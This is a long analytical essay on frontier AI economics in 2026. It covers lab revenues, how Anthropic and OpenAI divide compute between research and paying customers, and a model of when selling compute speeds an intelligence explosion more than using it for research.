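There are some signs that growth is slowing. The two companies' combined revenue nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026, then took about four months to double again. Anthropic's revenue grew nearly 50% from the second quarter to the third. That rate would multiply revenue about fivefold in a year, but it is much slower than in the first quarter, when revenue tripled. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (Fortune, December 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised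 revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

A few months of revenue growth can be misleading, though. Early in 2026 Epoch AI noticed that Anthropic's growth had slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year, just before the company had its best quarter ever. Growth seems to come in bursts when models become good enough for a new kind of work. OpenAI earned about $28 million in 2022, reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in 2023 after ChatGPT's success, and then slowed to tripling each year. Coding agents may have produced a second burst, which could fade in the same way. Even if it does, You and Bye expect revenue to keep growing for a while, because many potential customers haven't adopted the models that already exist. Sales could therefore keep paying for chips through a pause in technical progress.

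The supply of chips may limit growth before demand does. Epoch AI estimates that once leading developers can take little more compute from other users, quadrupling their compute each year would require total spending on AI chips and data centres to more than double annually, even allowing for better chips. That spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Four doublings would bring it to $16 trillion, about a seventh of current world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up the whole economy. The commercial loop would then operate across the economy, as it does in the model of Davidson and colleagues, and one company's sales would no longer be enough to fund it.

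### What large revenues say about takeoff speed

A takeoff paid for by sales needs AI that people want to buy long before the most powerful systems exist. Companies would spend years selling models somewhat weaker than those to come, and customers would have time to reorganise their work around them. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, quoted in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing about 19% a year. The most recent doubling in Davidson's data took 19 years.

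A fast takeoff can happen before AI earns large revenues, because AI can improve faster than customers adopt it. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them within about three years, but he thought companies and governments would take about ten years to use it for most of them, assuming developers could make it safe. A developer might also prefer to use its best models for research rather than sell access to them. Davidson estimated a roughly 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy when the first systems able to disempower humanity appeared.

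A method set out by a participant in a 2023 forum debate can be used to judge whether the revenues of 2026 should make anyone more confident of a slow takeoff. On the slow view, AI revenue is certain to pass through every level up to tens of trillions of dollars before growth becomes explosive. On the fast view, revenue just before the explosion could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps in between equally likely. Reaching $100 billion without an explosion rules out four of the six steps. This outcome had a one in three chance on the fast view and was certain on the slow view, so the odds shift threefold towards a slow takeoff. Someone who initially thought a fast takeoff three times as likely as a slow one would now consider them equally likely.

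Anthropic and OpenAI passed $100 billion in the summer of 2026. How much this should count depends on the range one assumes for the fast view.

| Revenue just before a fast takeoff | Shift towards slow takeoff at $100 billion | Total shift at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million to $10 trillion | 3 times | 6 times |
| $10 million to $100 trillion | 2.3 times | 3.5 times |
| $1 billion to $10 trillion | 2 times | 4 times |
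| $100 billion to $10 trillion | None | 2 times |

The lower end of the original range looks much too low. Another participant in the debate pointed out that translation alone was reportedly a $60 billion industry, and that computers had been able to do some of that work for decades. Few people who expected a fast takeoff would have bet against AI earning $1 billion a year before it happened. If the range starts at $1 billion, the shift is twofold.

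The same critic also denied that the fast view implies any range of sales. If the decisive systems will work on new principles, a theory of how suddenly they will improve implies nothing about sales of today's chatbots, just as conservation of energy doesn't determine how quickly a radioactive element decays. This objection is persuasive if sales reach $1 billion but much weaker if they reach $10 trillion, because ordinary AI would then have transformed the economy before the new systems arrived, as the slow view predicted.

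The calculation also doesn't account for when the explosion begins. If the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled every year, it would be around $550 billion in early 2028. An explosion that began then would be well within the range for a fast takeoff, so the speed of the takeoff depends heavily on how soon AI can automate research.

Revenue is also hard to use as a measure of speed. Large revenues show that AI mattered a great deal before an explosion, but they don't determine how long the explosion lasts once AI can match human researchers. Several years of strong sales could even shorten it by paying for the chips that the research loop would use. The revenues of 2026 are therefore decent evidence against a small, unprofitable project suddenly overtaking everyone, but weak evidence against an explosion that lasts a year.

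### If software progress levels off

A software explosion might stop before AI reaches its physical limits, because researchers have found most of the improvements that existing chips allow. Better algorithms would then add almost nothing to capability, so k in the three-term condition would fall towards zero. That would remove the research loop and the benefit of spending revenue on research, leaving only the middle term, in which sales pay for training compute and data. This term was 0.48 in the earlier example, so AI would still improve as chips arrived, but progress would stop accelerating unless revenue became much more responsive to capability. With the same values for compute and data, a 1% gain in capability would have to raise revenue by more than 1.67%.

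AI that could run factories and direct robots might achieve that, since it could sell its work to nearly every industry, but it would need enough factories and robots to work with. In Davidson's 2023 model, an unlimited supply of AI workers raises world output only about fourfold if technology and the stock of machines and buildings stay the same. Past that point, another power station or chip factory could add far more output than another trillion AI workers.

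Money would become more valuable again because it could buy what was scarce. Developers could also raise it more easily because they would have much better models to sell. With research producing less, they would have fewer reasons to keep chips from customers. Davidson thought developers in this position might suddenly start selling superhuman AI on a large scale.

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the algorithmic feedback loop might take a few months, while the others may take five to 20 years. New chip factories currently take four to five years, so five years is enough for about one generation of them and 20 years for four or five. Each generation could pay for a larger one, so a company that could finance factories early would have a lead that grew with each generation.

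## How do AI companies divide their compute now?

In the commercial loop, customers pay for a developer's chips but also use some of them. Anthropic spent at most 27% of its compute budget on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. OpenAI probably spent about half of its compute budget in 2025 on serving users, including those who pay nothing.

### The best figures for each company

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, and uses Anthropic's share-sale filing to add upper limits on the compute that serves its customers. The figures for Google, Meta and SpaceX are much cruder, showing how much compute goes to each broad part of the business but not how much goes to research.

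| Company and date | Share of compute | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About three quarters for research and development | Spending, including some safety work | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half for research and development | The same | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
| Anthropic, 2025 | About 60% for research and development | The same | Epoch AI, cited by Gan |
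| Anthropic, 2025 | At most 38% for paying customers | Spending, with free users and internal use left out | Gan, from the filing |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% for paying customers | The same | Gan, from the filing |
| Google, 2025 | About half for Google Cloud | Companies renting chips and businesses using Google's Gemini models | Google, cited by Epoch AI |
| Meta, mid-2025 | About half for frontier AI | Research and products together; recommending posts and adverts takes the rest | Outside estimates, cited by Epoch AI |
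| SpaceX, May 2026 | A little under half leased to Anthropic | Colossus 1, compared with all of xAI's compute at the end of 2025 | Calculated from Epoch AI's estimates |

Google, Meta and SpaceX have not published how they divide their compute between research and serving customers. Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind used slightly under half of Google's compute at the end of 2025, but that share includes running Gemini for users. Meta has probably shifted compute towards frontier AI since mid-2025, because it made frontier AI a priority late that year.

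OpenAI's research share fell between 2024 and 2025, but its research spending grew. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives OpenAI's reported cloud bill as $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. If research took three quarters of the bill in 2024 and half in 2025, research spending rose by about 60%, from $5.1 billion to $8.2 billion. Spending on everything else rose almost fivefold, from $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion.

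Anthropic, by contrast, seems to have reduced the share of its compute spending that goes to serving paying customers. Other uses made up at least 62% of its compute spending in 2025 and at least 73% in the first half of 2026, when its sales were growing faster than ever.

### Why the figures are hard to compare

Free users complicate the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. The estimates for OpenAI presumably count free ChatGPT users in the half of compute that isn't research. Gan's limits for Anthropic cover only paying customers, so free users fall into the remaining 73% along with research. If the OpenAI estimates also grouped free users with research, that combined share would have been more than half of its compute.

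Anthropic's 73% also includes its internal use of Claude, both for research, such as writing code for a training run, and for other work, such as drafting emails for the sales department.

Reinforcement learning makes it hard to tell research from inference. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, although the purpose is to build a better model. Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses them like this:

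- 20 chips adjust the model during training.
- 25 chips produce attempts for reinforcement learning.
- 15 chips run coding agents for the developer's own researchers.
- 40 chips serve customers.

This developer uses 80% of its chips for inference and 60% for research. The figures add up to more than 100% because some of the inference is for research. According to work that Gan cites, cloud companies can tell whether a job is training or inference, but that wouldn't show them how much of the inference was for customers.

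Shares of spending can also differ from shares of chip-hours. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud compute in 2025, but OpenAI estimated in an internal memo that Anthropic had about three quarters as much data centre capacity by the end of the year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for chips designed by Amazon and Google. Similarly, if a company trains models on cheap chips and serves customers on expensive ones, customers will account for a larger share of its spending than of its chip-hours.

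The companies also account differently for models hosted by cloud partners. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the compute and counts it as its own. OpenAI didn't pay for the compute that Microsoft used to sell access to OpenAI's models. Epoch AI thinks that compute could have been up to a quarter as large as OpenAI's own stock. Including it would lower OpenAI's research share in 2025 from about 50% to 40%.

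These differences are large enough that I wouldn't read much into a gap of ten percentage points between two companies.

### One pool of chips

Anthropic's filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", meaning that the capacity is interchangeable. The company moves it between research, model development, customers and its own staff as needs change. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes the software that makes this possible by assigning each job to a suitable chip across several cloud companies. Anthropic says the software took years of significant investment to build.

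According to Gan, Anthropic plans and assesses its pool of compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so the accounts give outsiders only an upper limit on how much customers use.

The chips are not perfectly interchangeable. The same filing warns that if Anthropic's needs change, it may be left with infrastructure that suits them poorly. Gan gives the example of compute built for training that has since ended. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025 ran Claude on cloud partners' own services, and Anthropic may not be able to move that capacity to research.

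Even if Anthropic could have moved compute freely between uses, cutting off every paying customer in the first half of 2026 would have given its other uses at most 37% more compute (27 divided by 73). That is more than the 23% that $50 billion might add to a leading developer's compute stock over a year, and the company would get it much sooner. But it could do this only once, and would lose its revenue.

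### A floor for research and limits for customers

Anthropic's finance chief has said that the company reserves a minimum amount of compute for model development, however much customers want. This rule sets no minimum for customers. Suppose the company has 100 chips and reserves at least 70 for development. If customers want only 20, development can use the other 80. If customers want 60, they get at most 30, and the company has to raise prices, limit usage or turn customers away.

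The accounts don't show how high the real floor is. Sozai's *Inside Anthropic’s $100 Billion Al Compute Commitment*, which summarises an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, reports that the chief spends 30–40% of their time on compute decisions. The company bases its forecasts on expected demand, but long lead times and rapid growth leave a wide "cone of uncertainty". If demand exceeds the forecast, a floor means customers bear more of the shortage.

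The filing calls Anthropic "first and foremost a research lab". In Mowshowitz's reading, the company's core business plan is to have AI build better AI, and it will lose to its rivals if it fails.

Recently added usage limits frustrated many Anthropic customers in 2026, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. Anthropic acknowledges in its filing that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity. Meanwhile, the upper bound on paying customers' share of spending fell from 38% to 27%, even though revenue more than tripled in the first quarter alone. We would expect this if Anthropic protected research during a surge in demand.

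Other explanations are possible. Anthropic may have learned to serve each customer with less compute, which would lower customers' share of compute without any rationing. Forrester also notes that prices still didn't cover the full cost of some usage. That would give a company reason to limit its heaviest users even when it has spare chips. And Anthropic has restricted the initial availability of some models for safety reasons rather than because chips were short.

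Gan concludes that Anthropic probably values research compute more than the revenue it could earn from customers. The evidence suggests this, but it would be stronger if Anthropic published how many requests it turned down and what those customers would have paid.

### AI-led research, safety and internal use

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) gives a rough breakdown of the company's research compute for one week, 13 to 20 July. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), AI-led research used about 12% of the compute for AI research and development, and safety work used about 6%.

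The two shares can't simply be added, because Claude can lead safety research too. Accounts also differ on what the 12% measures. Park's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a Korean summary, describes it as the share of AI-led research compute that went to safety. Both accounts give 6% as safety's share of the whole.

If research and development used about 73% of Anthropic's compute, safety work used a little over 4% of the total. This estimate is rough because the 73% measures spending over six months and includes spending on free users. Anthropic's staff also had to label the work as best they could. METR might have provided a check, but Anthropic dropped that part of its assessment.

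Safety research can be a large effort even with a small share of compute. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's point that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A safety team could have a fifth of the researchers and still use 6% of the chips. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years, but its compute has grown so much since then that this amount would be a tiny part of the total today.

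Anthropic's internal use of Claude has grown quickly. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code going into its products and systems. By mid-2026 Claude wrote more than 80%, The Decoder reports. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most popular internal platform.

Anthropic also estimated how much of its AI research and development Claude leads, meaning that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure was under 1% in February 2026 and about 26% in August. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic collected about 15,000 research tasks from internal records and grouped them into categories. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task, and a separate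 copy of Claude graded the level of automation. A model from another company, or a group of human experts, would be a more convincing judge.

If EconoTimes is right about the 12%, Claude led about a quarter of the work but used only about an eighth of the research compute. The figures come from different months, but the gap is plausible because writing code and analysing results need few chips, while people probably still make the main decisions about large training runs. As Claude takes over more of those decisions, AI-led research could come to use most of the compute even if the number of agents doesn't grow.

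### What a dollar of customer compute earns

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue of $11.6 billion was a little over twice its compute spending of $5.6 billion, as Forlini reports. But most of that compute wasn't serving paying customers. To find out what customer compute earns, we have to divide revenue by the part that was:

revenue per dollar of customer compute = revenue ÷ (compute spending × paying customers' share)

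In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's reported revenue was $4.8 billion (Smalera 2026, *Anthropic's S-1*), and it spent about $3 billion on compute, according to reports cited by Epoch AI. Adding the second quarter brings revenue for the half-year to about $16.4 billion and compute spending to about $8.6 billion. Paying customers used at most 27% of that compute, or $2.3 billion worth, so each dollar spent on compute for them brought in at least $7.10.

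The table adds the third quarter, using revenue from the November amendment to the filing and compute spending from Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Gan's limits only cover the period through June, so the last two rows show the third quarter under each limit.

| Period | Revenue | Compute spending | Paying customers' share | Their compute | Revenue per dollar of it |
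|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | At most 38% | At most $2.6 billion | At least $1.70 |
| First half of 2026 | $16.4 billion | $8.6 billion | At most 27% | At most $2.3 billion | At least $7.10 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 27% (assumed) | $2.7 billion | $6.40 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.8 billion | 38% (assumed) | $3.7 billion | $4.50 |

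The fourfold jump between 2025 and early 2026 is surprisingly large. Better coding agents, more efficient inference and tighter usage limits could all have contributed. Part of the jump may be an error, because the calculation combines press reports with audited accounts.

The $7.10 is also revenue, not profit, and it includes the share Anthropic passes on to cloud partners. That share was 8% of revenue in 2025. If it was the same in the first half of 2026, subtracting it leaves about $6.50. Customers are also paying for the results of earlier research, without which the same chips would earn far less.

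These averages can mislead a company deciding how to use its next chip. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion and its compute spending by $4.3 billion. That is $1.25 of extra revenue for each extra dollar of compute, well below the second-quarter average of about $2.10. Some of the new compute went to research, and some was expensive short-term capacity, so this doesn't show what an extra dollar spent on serving customers would have earned. But it suggests that the average overstated what the next dollar would earn.

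The return on extra customer compute depends heavily on whether customers are already waiting for it. If they are, Anthropic can sell another chip-hour at the current price and earn roughly the average return. If they aren't, it has to cut prices to sell more, and the cut applies to existing customers too. Gan cites an estimate that in the short run, a 1% price cut increases the use of language models by just over 1%. If the increase is 1.1%, an extra dollar of customer compute earns only 1 − 1/1.1, or 9%, of the average, which is about 65 cents instead of $7.10. If the increase is 2%, the extra dollar earns $3.55. One company's sales probably respond more strongly to a price cut than the whole market's, because a lower price also attracts customers from competitors.

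Anthropic earns more as soon as it gives more capacity to a business that pays per request. Raising the limit for a subscriber who has hit it earns nothing at first, because the subscriber has already paid for the month, but it may persuade them to stay.

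## When is compute worth more in research than in serving customers?

A developer that sells a chip-hour gives up some research now for money that can buy chips later. If those chips arrive in time and do more research than the developer gave up, selling makes the takeoff end sooner. A simple model can illustrate when that happens, but most of its inputs are assumptions.

### Why only accumulated research matters

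The model starts from an equation that Gan uses for progress during a takeoff:

speed of progress = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

F is capability, which rises from 0, when AI automates machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human experts in every field. K is the developer's total compute, and x is the share used for research. The elasticity ε determines how much extra research compute speeds up progress. φ(F) is the productivity of research done with AI of capability F, so it represents the research loop.

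Dividing both sides by φ(F) and adding up over the whole takeoff gives:

∫ dF/φ(F) = ∫ (xK)^ε dt

The left side is the fixed amount of research needed to get from 0 to 1, and the right side is the research capacity the developer accumulates. The takeoff ends when the two are equal, so the finishing date depends only on accumulated (xK)^ε.

In this equation, a given amount of research capacity brings the finish forward equally whenever the developer adds it. Early research makes all later research faster, but later research has better AI to work with, and the two advantages cancel out.

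Gan assumes that ε is 0.5 and that compute doubles every six months. If a developer then halves the share of its compute that goes to research in what would have been an 18-month takeoff, it finishes 4.1 months late, compared with 7.5 months if compute didn't grow. A developer that did no research for the first year and then returned to its usual share would finish only about five months late, because it would have four times as many chips by then. Gan (2026) also points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that a lab that starts a year late can repeat the original research path with an eighth of its compute instead of half.

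### Selling one chip-month

Suppose the developer moves one chip from research to serving customers for one month, and customers pay m times the chip's rental cost. An H100 rents for about $2,000 a month, so if m is 4, they pay $8,000. The developer uses this money to rent four H100s for a month of research. The lead time, L, is the delay between selling the chip-month and using the rented chips.

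Research has diminishing returns to compute when ε is below one, so a chip adds less once the developer has many more of them. If the research share and rents stay the same, the research gained for each unit given up is:

m × (K later/K now)^(ε−1)

Selling leads to an earlier finish if this result is above one and L is shorter than the time left. The table uses Gan's values for ε and compute growth, with m = 4.

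| What the money does | Calculation | Result | Better use of the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rents chips after 3 months | 4 × 1.41^(−0.5) | 3.4 | Customers |
| Rents chips after 12 months, before the explosion ends | 4 × 4^(−0.5) | 2 | Customers |
| Would rent chips after 12 months, but the explosion ends first | None | 0 | Research |
| Buys chips that arrive in month 3 of a 12-month explosion | See below | 0.5 | Research |

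The last row assumes that a chip works for 48 months and costs as much as 48 months' rent, so four months' rent buys a twelfth of a chip. Over the remaining nine months, that twelfth provides three quarters of a chip-month. Because the developer's other compute grows in the meantime, this is worth about half as much as the chip-month that the developer sold. The purchased chip still works after the explosion, but by then it can't bring the finish forward.

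Buying a new chip would be worthwhile in this 12-month explosion only if m were at least 8. If m were 4, the explosion would have to last at least 33 months, and the result would reach only 1.1 even if the takeoff outlasted the chip. This calculation understates the case for buying in a long takeoff because the new chip could serve customers first. It would earn back its price in a year and could pay for three more chips over the rest of its life. A developer with several years to go could repeat this and move the larger stock of chips to research later.

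### The break-even lead time

If the explosion lasts long enough, it is worth waiting for rented chips until compute growth reduces the result to one. With ε at 0.5 and compute quadrupling yearly, that takes 12 × log₂(m) months, or 24 months when m is 4. In a shorter explosion, the longest worthwhile wait is the time left.

The 24-month figure depends on ε, falling to 17 months if ε is 0.3 and rising to 60 if ε is 0.8. At an ε of one there are no diminishing returns, and the result is m however long the wait. Research speed behaves this way near the ceiling that a tight compute bottleneck creates. So a developer that is very short of chips for experiments may still do better by selling some chip-hours, provided that the money brings in more chips before the end. Such a shortage would also push up rents, which makes this harder.

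### What is m in practice?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two examples in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, using figures he said were not exact. In one, $50 billion of compute for customers supports $150 billion of revenue, so m is 3. In the other, a model costs $1 billion to run and brings in $4 billion, so m is 4. PitchBook (2026) estimated in June that Anthropic's gross margin was about 44%, which would make m about 1.8 if running models for customers was the whole cost of sales. Anthropic's accounts imply an average of at least $7.10 for the first half of 2026.

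But the developer is deciding about one more chip, which could earn as little as 65 cents per dollar if the developer has to cut prices to find buyers.

| m | Where it comes from | Result after 3 months | Result after 12 months | Break-even lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | Anthropic's average, first half of 2026 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 34 months |
| 4 | Amodei's higher example | 3.4 | 2.0 | 24 months |
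| 3 | Amodei's lower example | 2.5 | 1.5 | 19 months |
| 1.8 | PitchBook's margin | 1.5 | 0.9 | 10 months |
| 0.65 | Next chip, if buyers respond weakly to lower prices | 0.5 | 0.3 | None |

When a developer has customers waiting for compute, selling it to them is easily worth more than using it for research, unless there is too little time to turn the revenue into more chips. Selling may be worth less than research if no customers are waiting, even when the revenue can buy chips quickly.

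The results apply only to the first chips that the developer moves from research to serving customers. Each further chip leaves less compute for research now, which makes the remaining research chips more valuable. With m at 4, the developer should stop moving chips when its research compute L months from now will be 16 times what it is today. Total compute quadruples in a year, so for a 12-month lead time the research share could fall to about a quarter of next year's, for instance 12.5% now and 50% then. In practice m would fall as the developer sold more compute, so the developer should stop well before its research share gets that low.

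Amodei also expects companies to settle on a split between training and serving customers. He told Patel that raising training's share of compute from 50% to 70% would only allow a model about 1.4 times as large, so the extra money might be better spent on serving customers or hiring engineers. His argument is persuasive for a company that expects many more rounds of training. Patel objected that even diminishing returns could be very valuable if the product is a genius, and that seems right if the next model would start a short intelligence explosion.

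### Outside finance

A dollar of revenue can help a company buy more than a dollar's worth of chips, because investors use revenue to judge how much the company is worth. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, compares the valuations from two 2026 funding rounds with annualised revenue. OpenAI's $852 billion valuation in March was 35.5 times its revenue, and Anthropic's $965 billion valuation in May was at most 20.5 times its revenue.

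Companies sell only a small share of their equity in each funding round, so the amount they raise is a better guide. OpenAI's investors committed $122 billion when its annualised revenue was about $24 billion, or roughly $5 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic raised $65 billion on revenue of at least $47 billion, or about $1.40 for each dollar.

If each extra dollar of yearly revenue attracted investment at Anthropic's ratio, and the investment arrived as quickly as the revenue, the developer would have 2.4 times as much to spend. At OpenAI's ratio, it would have about six times as much. The result for buying chips in a 12-month explosion would rise from 0.5 to 1.2 or 3, respectively, making selling the better choice. If all the money came too late, the result would stay at zero.

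These ratios probably overstate the effect of an extra dollar, since investors also pay for technology and for growth they expect anyway. In Peterson's main calculation, about three quarters of each company's value comes from cash it will generate more than ten years later. Investors who expected an intelligence explosion within a year might care much more about a developer's research lead than about another three months of sales.

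Whether the developer is short of money also matters. Anthropic, with $131 billion on hand, was not. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*, OpenAI had nearly $7 billion of revenue and an operating loss of $12.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Its sales covered a little over a third of its operating costs, so it had more reason than Anthropic to care how investors would react to lost revenue.

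The model takes the growth of compute as given, which is reasonable for a small change in sales but not for a large one. Amodei told Patel that companies don't put everything into training because, without revenue, they couldn't raise money, make compute deals or buy more compute the following year. If a developer stopped serving customers altogether, its compute might therefore no longer quadruple, and it would still have to pay for the compute it had committed to.

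If the intelligence explosion ended within a year, most of these bills would come due afterwards. A developer confident of this could ignore them for a while, but it could go bankrupt if it was wrong.

### If compute gets dearer

If rents rise between the sale and the purchase, each dollar rents fewer chips, so the result must be divided by the ratio of the new rent to the old. With m at 4 and a three-month lead time, a 30% rise, like the one in early 2026, lowers the result from 3.4 to 2.6, and a doubling lowers it to 1.7. With a 12-month lead time, a doubling lowers it to exactly 1.

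Chip rents could rise much faster in an intelligence explosion. If they rose 3.5-fold within three months, matching the value of an extra chip-hour after a tenfold increase in research labour, research would be only just the better use of compute.

A developer can protect itself against rising compute prices by signing a contract at today's price before it has earned the money. It needs cash or credit, and a supplier willing to fix the price. Suppliers who also expect an intelligence explosion would want a higher price.

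### Rivals make an earlier finish worth more

Competition gives a developer more reason to use its chips in whichever way lets it finish sooner, whether that is serving customers or doing research. Rivals therefore don't change the choice for a developer that only wants to finish early, but they do for one that also values profit, because competition makes it willing to give up more profit to finish sooner.

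*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs competing for a commercial prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a given rival by about 1.08. A lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time instead of a third. At full speed, moving one more percentage point of compute into research lets a lab finish 0.11 months sooner, so the extra point raises its chance of winning by about 0.19 percentage points.

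To compare this with sales, suppose a lab spends on compute at a rate of $39 billion a year, Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026, throughout an 18-month takeoff. One percent of that compute costs about $590 million and, with m at 4, would earn about $2.4 billion from customers. If that money comes too late to buy chips and the lab can only keep it as profit, research is the better use when the prize is worth more than about $1.3 trillion. If spending doubled every six months, the threshold would be about $4.2 trillion. For comparison, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May.

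These figures depend heavily on how much a head start helps, which nobody has measured. Gan chose the value that makes the three labs put 50% of their compute into research. If a head start helped half as much, they would put in 8%, and if it helped twice as much, they would put in 95%, the most the model allows. The share also depends heavily on the number of labs, and would be 11% with two labs and 95% with four.

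Rivals also affect the choice. Customers one developer turns away may go to another, which can spend the revenue on chips. That favours selling in a slow takeoff, when the rival has time to use the money. But selling early puts a developer behind at first, even if it would finish sooner, and during that time it may lose customers and researchers to whoever has the best model. It also can't expect its rivals to slow down as much as it does. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its research share from 50% to 10%, the other two only go down to 46%.

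### If the explosion lasts longer than expected, or fizzles

A developer has to choose before it knows how long an explosion will last. When rented chips arrive after 12 months and m is 4, selling gives a result of 2 if the explosion lasts longer than 12 months and zero if it ends sooner. If finishing a month earlier is equally valuable in both cases, selling is better as long as the chance of an explosion shorter than 12 months is below 50%. The break-even chance is about 33% if m is 3 and 72% if m is 7.1. If m is 1.8, research is better even if the explosion is certain to last longer than 12 months.

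Progress may also speed up for a while and then slow down before AI far surpasses human experts. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an acceleration that sustains itself at one moment may not last, because the strength of each feedback changes as AI improves. So a developer that sees its research accelerating can't be sure the acceleration will continue.

In the simplest case, research done during a fizzle turns out to be worth nothing, and the sales that the developer gave up are a pure loss. The developer should then choose research only if the chance of a real explosion is high enough to make up for this. Using the lab with steady compute spending of $39 billion a year, and assuming again that it can only keep the revenue as profit, the break-even chance is:

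| Value of the prize | Break-even chance if m is 4 | Break-even chance if m is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | Research is never better | 63% |
| $2 trillion | 63% | 31% |
| $5 trillion | 25% | 13% |
| $10 trillion | 13% | 6% |

For example, if the prize is worth $5 trillion and m is 4, research is the better use of compute when the developer thinks a real explosion is more than 25% likely. Davidson estimates a 10–40% chance of a very large software explosion. Because that range includes 25%, two well-informed developers could reasonably make opposite choices.

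The true break-even chances are probably somewhat lower, because research is rarely worthless. If an explosion stalled after six months, the developer would still have better models to sell, and it might win back many of the customers it had turned away. A company with large debts would fare worse, because it might not survive long enough to sell those models.

Getting the timing wrong can cost a developer as much as an intelligence explosion that fizzles. Amodei told Patel that a company that bought $10 trillion of compute for a "country of geniuses" in mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the geniuses came in mid-2028. Shifting existing chips from customers to research is less risky, because the developer can usually shift them back within weeks.

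### What the model leaves out

The model counts every earlier finish as a gain, which leaves out safety. A developer may need time to test its systems and learn how to control them, so selling compute can be useful even when it delays the finish. But if the developer uses the revenue to rent enough chips to finish sooner, selling leaves less time for safety work. That work may also need chips. The model also leaves out what developers learn from customers, and it treats all research compute alike, although a chip that runs AI researchers may be worth more or less than one that runs experiments.

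Economists who study how developers divide their resources in a race have mostly looked at the split between speed and safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines how changes in the price of compute affect safety. In its model, developers buy compute and divide it between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of a disaster that would harm everyone.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also model firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. They find that if each firm has more resources, human-level AI is always expected to arrive sooner. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts the industry towards speed. Above a certain market size, firms race even though they expect reaching their goal to leave them worse off. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition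 may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, the model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first. That assumption fits a short, decisive explosion better than a slow takeoff in which several companies keep selling similar products.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed at every moment, from a complete pause to full speed. When the best AI is more advanced than safety methods can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are level, both pause when AI is only slightly beyond that point, but they race when it is far beyond it.

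Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competition can push firms to deploy AI too early, because the first to deploy gains an advantage. It can also make firms wait too long, because each hopes to learn from the others' experience.

None of these models includes the choice between using compute for research and selling it to earn money for more chips. Gan leaves customer revenue out of the labs' payoff, and acknowledges that including it could change how fast the labs race.

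## Would a company keep its strongest model off the market?

A developer can give a new model to its own researchers and continue selling an older one, as Anthropic did for several months in 2026. It keeps most of its revenue this way, while its rivals have to work with weaker tools.

### Withholding a model frees few chips

A company frees a lot of compute only if it takes chips away from customers and uses them for research. Delaying a model's release or selling it only to selected customers frees little, though people often confuse these three decisions.

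Suppose a developer has 100 chips and uses 27 of them to serve customers. If it keeps a new model to itself, customers go on using the old one on the same 27 chips, and research still has 73. If it cuts customers to 10 chips, for example by tightening usage limits, research gains 17, an increase of 23%.

Withholding a new model can still help a company that is short of chips. The model may be larger, so each request takes more chip time, and it may attract new customers. If releasing it would raise the number of chips needed to serve customers from 27 to 40, the company avoids needing 13 more by withholding it.

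### Reasons to keep a model

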